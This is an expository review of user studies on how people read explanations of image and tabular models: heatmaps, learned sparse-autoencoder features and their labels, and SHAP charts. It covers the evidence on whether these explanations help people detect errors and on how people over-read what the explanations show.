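*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. The 320 lay participants saw photographs with the network's label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was right. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

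One group had no further help. Two groups also saw heatmaps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the label's score. As a control, another group saw heatmaps from a different network, trained to find the most eye-catching object in any picture, so these heatmaps contained no information about the classifier. The last group instead saw the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier treated as most similar.

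| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. They did about as well with a heatmap that ignored the classifier as with one that explained it. On images of dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with no added aid.

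These averages come from a deliberately hard set of pictures. A third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to make the network fail, and another third were ordinary photographs the network had misclassified. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group that judged dog pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a certain confidence score would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence scores reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. The control heatmap also beat the confidence cut-off by at least about 6 points, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object, which doesn't require people to learn anything about the classifier.

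On ordinary photographs of dogs, the confidence cut-off was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than that with or without heatmaps, and only the group shown similar photographs did better, at 82.9%. A heatmap over a dog usually covers a broad part of its body and doesn't single out the feature that distinguishes its breed. It shows the reader which area the network used, but the reader needs to know what about the dog led to the label.

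Knowing the methods didn't seem to solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm comparison with the lay participants, but nothing suggests that the experts benefited more from the heatmaps.

Scores computed without human readers also predicted participants' accuracy poorly. Three common ones measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box people drew around the object. Their correlation with participants' accuracy was never higher than 0.22, and was close to zero for Extremal Perturbation.

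### Heatmaps designed to reveal the answer

Unfaithful heatmaps might explain all of these results. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested how much a heatmap could help at best, using artificial "oracle" heatmaps. The highlighting followed simple rules that depended on the model's output and were designed to help people with the task.

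In one task, participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains for a bus or railway station, but one had learned from wrongly labelled data to detect cars, vans and trucks. For each of 12 test photographs, participants chose the model that was more likely to be right. In the other task, the researchers blurred a large rectangle in each photograph, and participants predicted whether a model's output would change.

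In the first task, if a model detected a bus or train, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle, provided the image contained one. If the model did not detect a bus or train, its heatmap highlighted some other object. When both models gave the same output, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. Someone who knew these rules could always identify the better model by comparing the two maps, but participants had to work the rules out from 32 training examples.

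The 43 recruits all had some experience with machine learning. Some saw heatmaps only with the training examples and others saw them throughout.

| Heatmaps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
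| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the oracle may still have helped. With about six people in each group, each average has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the study could easily have missed real gains as large as the 8 and 11 points observed for people who saw the oracle throughout.

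Even so, people chose the wrong model about a quarter of the time when the heatmaps showed them the answer. Their explanations of what the highlighting meant varied widely. People can fail to understand a heatmap that contains the right information, so better attribution methods alone may not be enough.

The participants' written descriptions suggest that heatmaps change what people notice. The main difference between the two models was that one mistook cars for buses and trains. Five of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps mentioned this, compared with three of the 24 with real heatmaps and one of the six with none.

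In the blurring task, the heatmaps seem to have distracted people from an easier clue. If the model had detected no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring part of it did not change the output. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did, which is a large gap, though the groups are small. Some of the others offered elaborate theories, such as that the model responded to streaks of similar colour.

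### Why the results depend on the task

The studies described so far disagree, which is unsurprising given their different tasks, networks and participants. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies found by early 2024. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found a harmful effect and 70% found no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

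Heatmaps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the picture. They helped most consistently when people looked for faults and biases, such as a network's reliance on something in the background. To find such a fault, a person mainly needs to know which parts of the image affect the network's output.

The review describes a set of experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which participants always had to predict the network's output. Heatmaps helped when the network had a bias and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people understand why a network often confused two similar species of fox. The fox heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost the same because the relevant features were in the same places. The species differed in the properties of those features, which the heatmaps did not show.

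The same limit appears in a study where people estimated the age of faces. Heatmaps did not improve their accuracy, and deliberately distorted heatmaps did no more harm than normal ones. Most people already know where to look for wrinkles, but they need to know how many years a wrinkle adds to the estimate, which a heatmap doesn't show.

Whether heatmaps helped also depended on whether the AI was right. When people judged the AI, heatmaps were usually more helpful if it was wrong, since a highlight in a strange place can warn a viewer that the prediction is unreliable. When people judged the picture, heatmaps helped only if the AI was right, because they then drew attention to useful evidence. If the AI was wrong, they could lead people to repeat its error. Exceptions included the confusable foxes, where heatmaps didn't help with the AI's mistakes either.

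Heatmaps consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. Participants who saw heatmaps as feedback during training later classified new pictures more accurately, even with no heatmaps shown. A heatmap can show a beginner which part of a bird or butterfly to look at, and the beginner then works out which property of that part matters by comparing many labelled examples.

### Doctors and medical images

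Doctors use heatmaps mainly to judge images, the kind of task where the review found the least benefit. Only about 9% of the studies it covers involved experts in the subject of the images. Adding heatmaps to AI support usually did not make doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

The clearest example is a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, in which doctors examined retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. According to the review, heatmaps improved accuracy when the disease was present but reduced it when the eye was healthy, because doctors reported damage that wasn't there. One likely reason is that a heatmap can also colour a healthy eye, and a doctor who expects the colour to mark a lesion may see one.

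A 2023 study by Jungmann and colleagues found that heatmaps alone did not improve diagnoses, but heatmaps combined with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. The improvement may have come from the predictions. In a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, doctors with heatmaps did no better than the AI alone.

The effect of a heatmap's design can depend on the reader's experience. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to look for fractures. More experienced radiologists were more accurate with finely detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. Less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with a scheme that used red for the presence of a fracture and blue for its absence.

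These studies measured diagnoses, which are only indirect evidence of how well the doctors read the heatmaps. The overdiagnosis of healthy eyes is better evidence of misreading, since the doctors apparently took the colour as a sign of disease.

Heatmaps don't show what the network detected in the highlighted area, so some researchers add that information, for example by showing other pictures in which the network detected the same thing. In every study of this kind that the review covers, people did better with the combination than with an ordinary heatmap.

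## How people read features a vision model has learned

Instead of scoring pixels, an explanation can score the features that a network formed in training and show readers what each one responds to. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, used this approach to explain why a network labelled a photograph of a lizard "American chameleon". Their explanation named five internal features and gave each a percentage:

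- "lizards" (40.62%)
- "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21.35%)
- "elongated green leaves or stems" (21.29%)
- "rough, scaly texture" (8.60%)
- "circular holes or openings" (8.14%)

Each feature came with a heatmap over the lizard photograph and with six other photographs that strongly activated it. A language model had named each feature based on those six photographs.

The result resembles a SHAP chart because every score has a name beside it, but each name is a guess based on examples. For instance, the name "circular holes or openings" came from pictures of cassette reels and birdhouses, but in the lizard photograph the feature marked the animal's eye.

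### Where the features come from

Most of the networks in this research are *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into a grid of patches and represent each patch as a list of several hundred numbers, called activations. A single position in that list, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts the list into a much longer one, whose entries are called features and are almost all zero. In one typical setup, it turns 768 numbers into 7,680 features, of which at most 38 are nonzero for any patch. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one thing.

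People find these features easier to understand than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people from outside the field looked at examples of both without knowing which was which, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. They rated the features higher at every layer. The researchers also described about 6,600 features by hand. One responded to the foreheads of various animals, but others, especially in the middle layers, were much harder to describe, such as one for the narrow space between two objects. For some features, the example pictures showed a clear pattern that the researchers struggled to put into words.

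### What a feature stands for and how much it contributed

A reader can misunderstand a learned feature's meaning, its score, or both. The score is simplest when the network's output for a label is a weighted sum of its features. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, define a feature's contribution in such a network as

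$$\text{contribution}_i = w_i \, z_i$$

where *z_i* is how active feature *i* is in this picture and *w_i* is its weight for the label in question.

Suppose a feature that responds to water has an activation of 3 and weights of 2 for "duck" and −1 for "camel". It adds 6 to the "duck" score and subtracts 3 from the "camel" score. The example pictures and the activation are the same for both labels, so a person who correctly recognises the feature as "water" still can't tell which label it supported. The contribution of 6 to "duck" is also correct even if someone mistakenly names the feature "boats".

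When more layers follow the feature, the output is no longer a simple sum, so researchers have to estimate the feature's contribution. Readers also need to know what total the percentages refer to. The five percentages for the lizard add up to 100, so they are apparently shares of the five features shown, not of everything the network used. A reader who concluded that the "lizards" feature supplied two fifths of all the evidence would probably be overstating its role.

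The user studies below test whether people know what a feature stands for, but not whether they correctly interpret how much it contributed to a prediction.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compared six vision transformers using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two, one small and one medium-sized, had learned from labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four were medium-sized *foundation models*, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from pictures alone.

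The researchers chose one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and used the same photographs for every model. For each photograph and model, they selected the three features with the largest estimated contributions to the model's prediction.

Participants saw an artificial image designed to activate the feature strongly, nine photographs that also activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

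To score a click, the researchers computed a heatmap of the feature for the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and *m* the share of pixels below the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel that has a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one that has a higher value than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the paper calls chance, but random clicks would average 0.4 in this example because most pixels are below average.

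Earlier studies used an easier test in which people saw pictures that activated a feature strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that people could partly solve this by elimination. A person might notice that corn appears in all the weakly activating pictures and rule out the new picture with corn in it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative pictures from the middle of the range, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Asking people to click on a location instead prevents this strategy because there is no wrong alternative to rule out.

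The researchers gave the written descriptions two scores. For *plausibility*, they cropped the most active area from each of the nine photographs and used a version of CLIP to measure how similar the crops were to the description. Descriptions paired with crops from the wrong feature averaged 0.19. *Agreement* measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Training | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
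|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ViT | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Small ViT | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate the features of every model fairly well, but the medium supervised model beat all four foundation models of the same size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The small supervised model's lead on clicks disappeared when the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method. It fell to 69.2, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, while the medium supervised model stayed first with 73.8.

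People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement. Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, as it was with heatmaps and table charts.

### Why more capable models were not easier to read

The foundation models classify photographs more accurately than the supervised ones, but their features were harder to interpret. Across the six models, click scores had a correlation of −0.48 with classification accuracy, −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects, and 0.12 with accuracy at identifying which patches belong to the same object. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

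*Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that a model's capability and its interpretability are largely unrelated. Six models are too few to establish this, because only a very strong correlation would be significant in so small a sample. The results do show that a model can improve at its tasks without its features becoming easier for people to understand.

Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, strongly predicted people's scores. It had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. If a feature is active only on a bird's beak, people can see where to look in the examples, but if it is active across the bird, the branch and the sky, they have to guess what those areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.

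Part of this relationship could come from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality, score the clicks and crop the photographs. But the agreement score, which compares only people's words, shows the same pattern.

People also did better with models that more closely matched their own judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on finer comparisons, such as between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that foundation models may form features that are useful for the task but match no human concept. If so, better example pictures would not fully solve the problem.

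### Predicting how active a feature will be

A person can click in the right place with only a rough idea of the feature. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked for much more detailed predictions. They divided photographs of birds into 16 squares and marked a feature's activation in each square as low, medium or high. Participants studied five of these photographs and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random.

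Because this took 25 minutes on average, the study covered only two features, which the researchers identified as "branches" and "water". The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The results therefore describe the 16 people who had at least some idea of what they were looking at.

The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. People averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Individual scores varied widely, especially for water, with a standard deviation of 0.31. A language model given written captions of the squares scored higher, with 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

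Most people correctly named branches and water, so naming the features was easier than predicting their activations. One participant could see how squares with low activations differed from those with medium activations, but not how medium differed from high. A reader who knows only the name "water" cannot tell whether ripples count for more than a calm surface, or how much water a square must contain.

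These two clear features were also probably easier than most, so the human results likely overstate how well people would predict a typical one. When the language model did the same kind of test on 200 features from the same autoencoder, using a finer scale, it averaged only 0.35. However, no person took that larger test, and poor captions could also have lowered the score.

### Choosing and rating labels

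Many studies don't test prediction and ask people only whether a feature's label looks right. For *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels neurons automatically, three raters per neuron saw the ten pictures that activated that neuron most and rated its label on a five-point scale. On average, they agreed with the labels.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge explanations of eight photographs, each with five named features like those for the lizard. In 78% of answers, people agreed that a feature's name described a pattern shared by the example pictures it came from, but in only 61% did they agree that it described the highlighted area in the photograph being explained. For the feature with the largest contribution, the two figures were 94% and 85%, but for the others, agreement about the highlighted area was between 52% and 58%.

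One feature was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" based on pictures of things such as matchsticks. In a photograph that the network labelled "cheeseburger", the feature highlighted the French fries. The language model explained that fries have a similar shape and that people often eat them with cheeseburgers. It had been instructed to look for such associations even when the named object was absent. A language model with those instructions can find a plausible reason for almost any mismatch, when the better conclusion might be that the feature's name should not have included "wooden".

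Benou and Riklin Raviv tested a naming method that uses where in a picture a feature is active. Older methods match a feature to the whole picture, so they may name a feature for licence plates "car". In a survey, 32 people looked at 15 features for which the new method and *CLIP-Dissect* gave different labels. For each feature, they chose between the two labels, a random label and "none of the above". Overall, they preferred the new method's labels.

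People preferred Benou and Riklin Raviv's method, but it was wrong more often than right in a separate test without human judges, so such a preference does not guarantee that most labels are correct. The test treated the outlines of 40 kinds of object part, such as a car's side mirror, as perfect features with known names. Choosing from 51 options, the method gave the correct name for 45% of the parts and the name of the whole object for another 20%. *CLIP-Dissect* gave the correct name for 37.5%. The candidate labels differed between this test and the survey, so the 45% is not an estimate of how many labels in the survey were correct.

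### Why agreement on a label does not make it true

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that asking raters about the most strongly activating pictures measures only *recall*, which here means the share of those pictures that contain the named thing.

If the ten pictures that most activate a licence-plate feature all show cars from the front or back, every rater can truthfully agree that "car" fits. But the feature is inactive for cars photographed from the side, which no rater saw. The raters checked only whether the concept applies where the feature is most active. Semantic match also requires the feature to be active wherever the concept applies, which they did not check.

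*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches into which the network cuts the picture. The feature does not respond when the same corner is split between patches, so the label "L-shaped corner" describes its strongest examples well but is wrong for many other corners.

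A label can also fail to describe a feature's weaker activations. Chiaburu and colleagues used a language model to label a feature from captions of its top pictures, which produced the label "green vegetation". Those pictures contained grass and leaves, with activations of 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But two squares showing a bird's feathers scored 3, and a square of cloudy sky scored 6, as high as a leaf. In new pictures, a square of water scored 2, although the label implied 0.

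The label was still useful, since predictions based on it correlated at 0.76 with the actual activations. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the captions, which came from another model that could have missed a leaf at the edge of the sky. But someone who trusted the label would sometimes wrongly conclude from an activation that the image contained plants.

Several labels can correctly describe the same examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that are active in nearly identical places in nearly identical pictures. One represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is. Raters who saw only those pictures could not tell which description belonged to which feature.

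Gu and colleagues measured how much a written label reveals about a feature by asking a language model which of two similar pictures would activate the feature more. Given only the label, the model was right between 59% and 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and network, where guessing would score 50%. It did somewhat better when given the pictures that activated the feature most instead of the label. Adding pictures with low activations raised its accuracy further, to between 68% and 77%. Pictures that don't activate a feature help to rule out labels that are too broad. That reason would apply to people too, though they may not benefit in the same way.

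Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, propose judging a label by its correlation with activations over a whole dataset:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here *a_i* is the feature's activation on picture *i*, *c_i* records whether the named concept is present, *N* is the number of pictures, *μ* is an average, and *σ* is a standard deviation. A label scores lower if the feature is active when the concept is absent or inactive when it is present.

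Measuring whether a label fits all the pictures is harder than measuring whether people approve of it for the top ones. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check every picture for one label would cost about $600, though choosing informative pictures greatly reduces the cost. Their raters also made mistakes 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If lizards appeared in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 other pictures. Researchers therefore need to combine several people's answers to tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong label or a rater's mistake.

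### How close a name comes to a column heading

A good name gives a learned feature some of the clarity of a table column. A reader who sees "water" beside a score can ask whether water is a sensible reason for the prediction.

The name of a feature that a vision model has learned is less dependable than a column heading in a table. A doctor who doesn't understand "systolic blood pressure" can look it up, but looking up "water" would not show whether a feature with that name also responds to wet roads.

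A learned feature may not reappear when the analysis is repeated. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a test in which a second autoencoder was trained on each model, with only the random starting values changed. Close counterparts were found for 84% of the original features in DINOv2 but only about 50% in CLIP and DINOv3. Retraining a hospital's risk model doesn't change what its blood pressure column means, but after retraining an autoencoder, people may have to name many of the features again.

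## Over-reading: concluding more than the attribution states

People over-read an attribution when they draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Most participants in the house-price quiz did this when they used a SHAP chart to say how the price would change if a feature's value were higher.

Suppose a SHAP chart for a model of diabetes risk accurately gives a person's body mass index (BMI) a score of −6. A reader who concludes that gaining weight would lower the prediction has over-read the score. A reader who mixes up the colours and takes the score for +6 has instead misread the chart, and one who accepts a score of −6 when the model never used BMI has trusted an unfaithful attribution. Clearer charts can prevent misreading and better methods can prevent unfaithful scores, but people can still over-read a clear chart of accurate scores.

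An over-read conclusion may still be true. Most people would guess that a higher BMI raises a model's estimate of diabetes risk, and they would often be right, whatever the chart showed. To detect over-reading, researchers therefore have to ask whether people know when a display lacks the information needed to answer a question.

### What people think a chart can answer

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) put such questions to 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that used up to seven measurements, such as glucose and BMI, to predict whether a person had a high risk of a disease. For about half of them, the model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each measurement, and for the others it was a decision tree, which applies a series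 of yes-or-no tests. The researchers could read both models directly and made sure that every explanation was accurate, so any mistakes could not have come from unfaithful explanations.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of feature importance, showing how much each measurement mattered to the model overall
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction would change with two of the measurements while the rest stay the same
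- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change in one person's measurements that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled only one of them, for example whether glucose was the most important measurement. With the bar chart, the other statement was that raising two measurements, such as BMI and insulin, would raise the predicted risk, which the bars couldn't show because they had no signs. With the decision surface and the counterfactual, the other statement was that the two measurements shown were the most influential for that person. The researchers had picked the two on the decision surface at random from those the model used.

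| Explanation | Correct on information it stated | Recognised information it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The paper plots these three figures without giving exact values, so they are estimated here from the coefficients of its statistical model. Participants usually understood the bar chart, but they recognised its limits less than a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among the three answers.

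Participants were also confident in their mistakes. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 72.4 for questions about stated information and 66.7 for questions about unstated information. For the bar chart alone, confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. People who over-read the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who realised that it didn't contain the answer. People who did well on stated information were not significantly better at spotting what was missing.

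The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that people are more likely to over-read explanations that are easy to understand. The model itself was hard to understand, yet people over-read it about as often as the bar chart. Only the counterfactual did significantly better than the others, and some people may have chosen the correct answer, "cannot infer", because the counterfactual confused them.

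Participants answered "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four. By the figures above, they chose it for roughly 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was not, so they could barely distinguish the two kinds of statement.

The bar chart described the whole model, but people over-read attributions for single cases in much the same way. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When it lacked something they wanted to know, they seldom concluded that the information was missing, and instead made a plausible assumption to work out an answer. Some explanations were curves showing how one case's prediction would change with a column's value. These curves do not rank the columns, but all the participants tried to infer a ranking from their slopes or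 shapes.

### From a highlighted place to a concept

Viewers of a heatmap often name the object under the colour and assume that the network has learned to recognise it. This doesn't follow, because the same pixels can contain many concepts. The mistake is most tempting with images, where viewers have to decide for themselves what the highlighted pixels represent.

Researchers make this inference too. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers about agents, programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. They found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used heatmaps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or was doing, but only three were tested further. One test consisted only of collecting more heatmaps from other runs of the game, while the other two involved changing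 what was on the screen.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

They then trained their own agents and tested three explanations that the heatmaps suggested. In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top bricks, and people often say that trained agents learn to aim for tunnels. One heatmap seemed to confirm this by strongly highlighting a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it. Instead, the highlight weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the bricks,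 ball and paddle together did not preserve the highlight either.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it at intervals with zero or a random number. These changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the score affected its play. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same however badly the agent played. The heatmaps identified the score as important without showing how the agent used it.

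Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, although nearby enemies had seemed to be highlighted more strongly, as if the agent had learned to respond to nearby threats. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations between distance and highlighting were between −0.06 and 0.04.

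These tests covered one agent per game, so they do not disprove other papers' claims about other agents. They also cannot show whether the Breakout agent had no concept of a tunnel or had one that the heatmap failed to reveal. In either case, a viewer could not learn from the original heatmap that the agent aimed at tunnels.

A heatmap can also highlight an object because the object stands out in the picture. In a well-known case from 2019, heatmaps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. Many people took this as evidence that heatmaps show what a network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps would highlight a watermark even if it carried no information about the class.

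Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the same translucent watermark. In a second version, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their score fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89 whether or not the watermark predicted the class in the test pictures.

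Attribution to the watermarked area depended much more on whether a test picture had a watermark than on whether the network had learned to use it as a clue. With all five attribution methods, the area received roughly twice the average attribution for every network, and the most for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Across the networks and test pictures, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in attribution to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue or evenly spread in training explained at most 3%.

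Another experiment used brightened and darkened photographs of animals and vehicles. With four of the five methods, brightening a photograph raised the share of attribution assigned to lightness, whether or not lightness predicted the class in the training data.

Clark and colleagues traced part of this effect to how computers store pictures, normally with larger numbers for brighter pixels. They retrained the networks with the numbers reversed, which left the pictures looking the same. Adding a watermark now lowered the attribution to that area with two of the methods, and with a third method for most of the networks. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, apparently because of its sharp edges.

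These heatmaps may still be faithful, because a watermark can change a network's output without being a clue to the class. It might make a dog harder to see, or the network might use those pixels to infer what lies underneath. A viewer could therefore be right about all the networks in concluding that the watermark affected the output, but would be right only about those trained on the first version in concluding that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs. The experiment had no human participants, but the heatmaps differed so little that they would give a viewer little help in telling the networks apart.

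### From a contribution to the effect of a change

Tabular features have predefined meanings, so readers don't have to guess what each one represents, but this also makes the scores easier to over-read. Blood pressure and BMI can go up or down, so a signed bar beside their names looks like a prediction of what would happen if they did. Few people looking at a heatmap would wonder what would happen if one pixel became brighter.

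The inference fails because a SHAP score compares the current value with a baseline, whereas the effect of a change depends on what the model does with other values. In a model that simply adds up weighted columns, with the average case as the baseline, the score of column *i* is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where *w_i* is the column's weight, *x_i* is its value in this case and *x̄_i* is its average value. Raising the value by one unit changes the output by *w_i*, whatever the score is.

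Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for every unit of BMI and the average BMI is 27. For a person with a BMI of 24, the attribution for BMI is 2 × (24 − 27) = −6. The attribution is negative because this person's BMI is below average, but gaining a unit would raise the prediction by 2 points. Someone who concluded from the negative attribution that a higher BMI lowers the risk would be wrong. In *Explanation Navigator*, participants made this kind of inference from a negative attribution.

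When columns interact, the size of the score can also be misleading. In the earlier worked example, removing *a* lowers the output by 6, although its score is 4. In other models, risk falls and then rises as a column's value increases, so a single score cannot show how raising or lowering the value would change the risk.

Whether a conclusion counts as over-reading depends on the attribution method. A reader can correctly infer the effect of a tiny change in an input from a plain gradient but not from a SHAP score, even if the two charts look the same.

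### From one case to the whole model

The same value can get a different attribution score for another loan applicant, because the score also depends on the other columns. A reader who has seen credit history get the longest bar for a few applicants may wrongly conclude that the model always relies on it. Tables make this generalization tempting because every row has the same columns. With images, the viewer must first interpret a highlighted patch as a concept, such as "rails", before generalizing about it.

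*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether people overestimate how much they learn about a model from explanations of single cases. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The cells were coloured by SHAP score, red if the value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the rows, load new ones, and enter an imaginary applicant to see the model's prediction. The model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), used seven columns.

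Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and another 107 took part online alone. After exploring the table, participants wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding after each step on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they understood the columns' relative importance, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the exact importance of particular values and possible interactions.

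| Average rating of own understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the people supervised by a researcher and 72% of those online rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the scores. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People often think they understand how something such as a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

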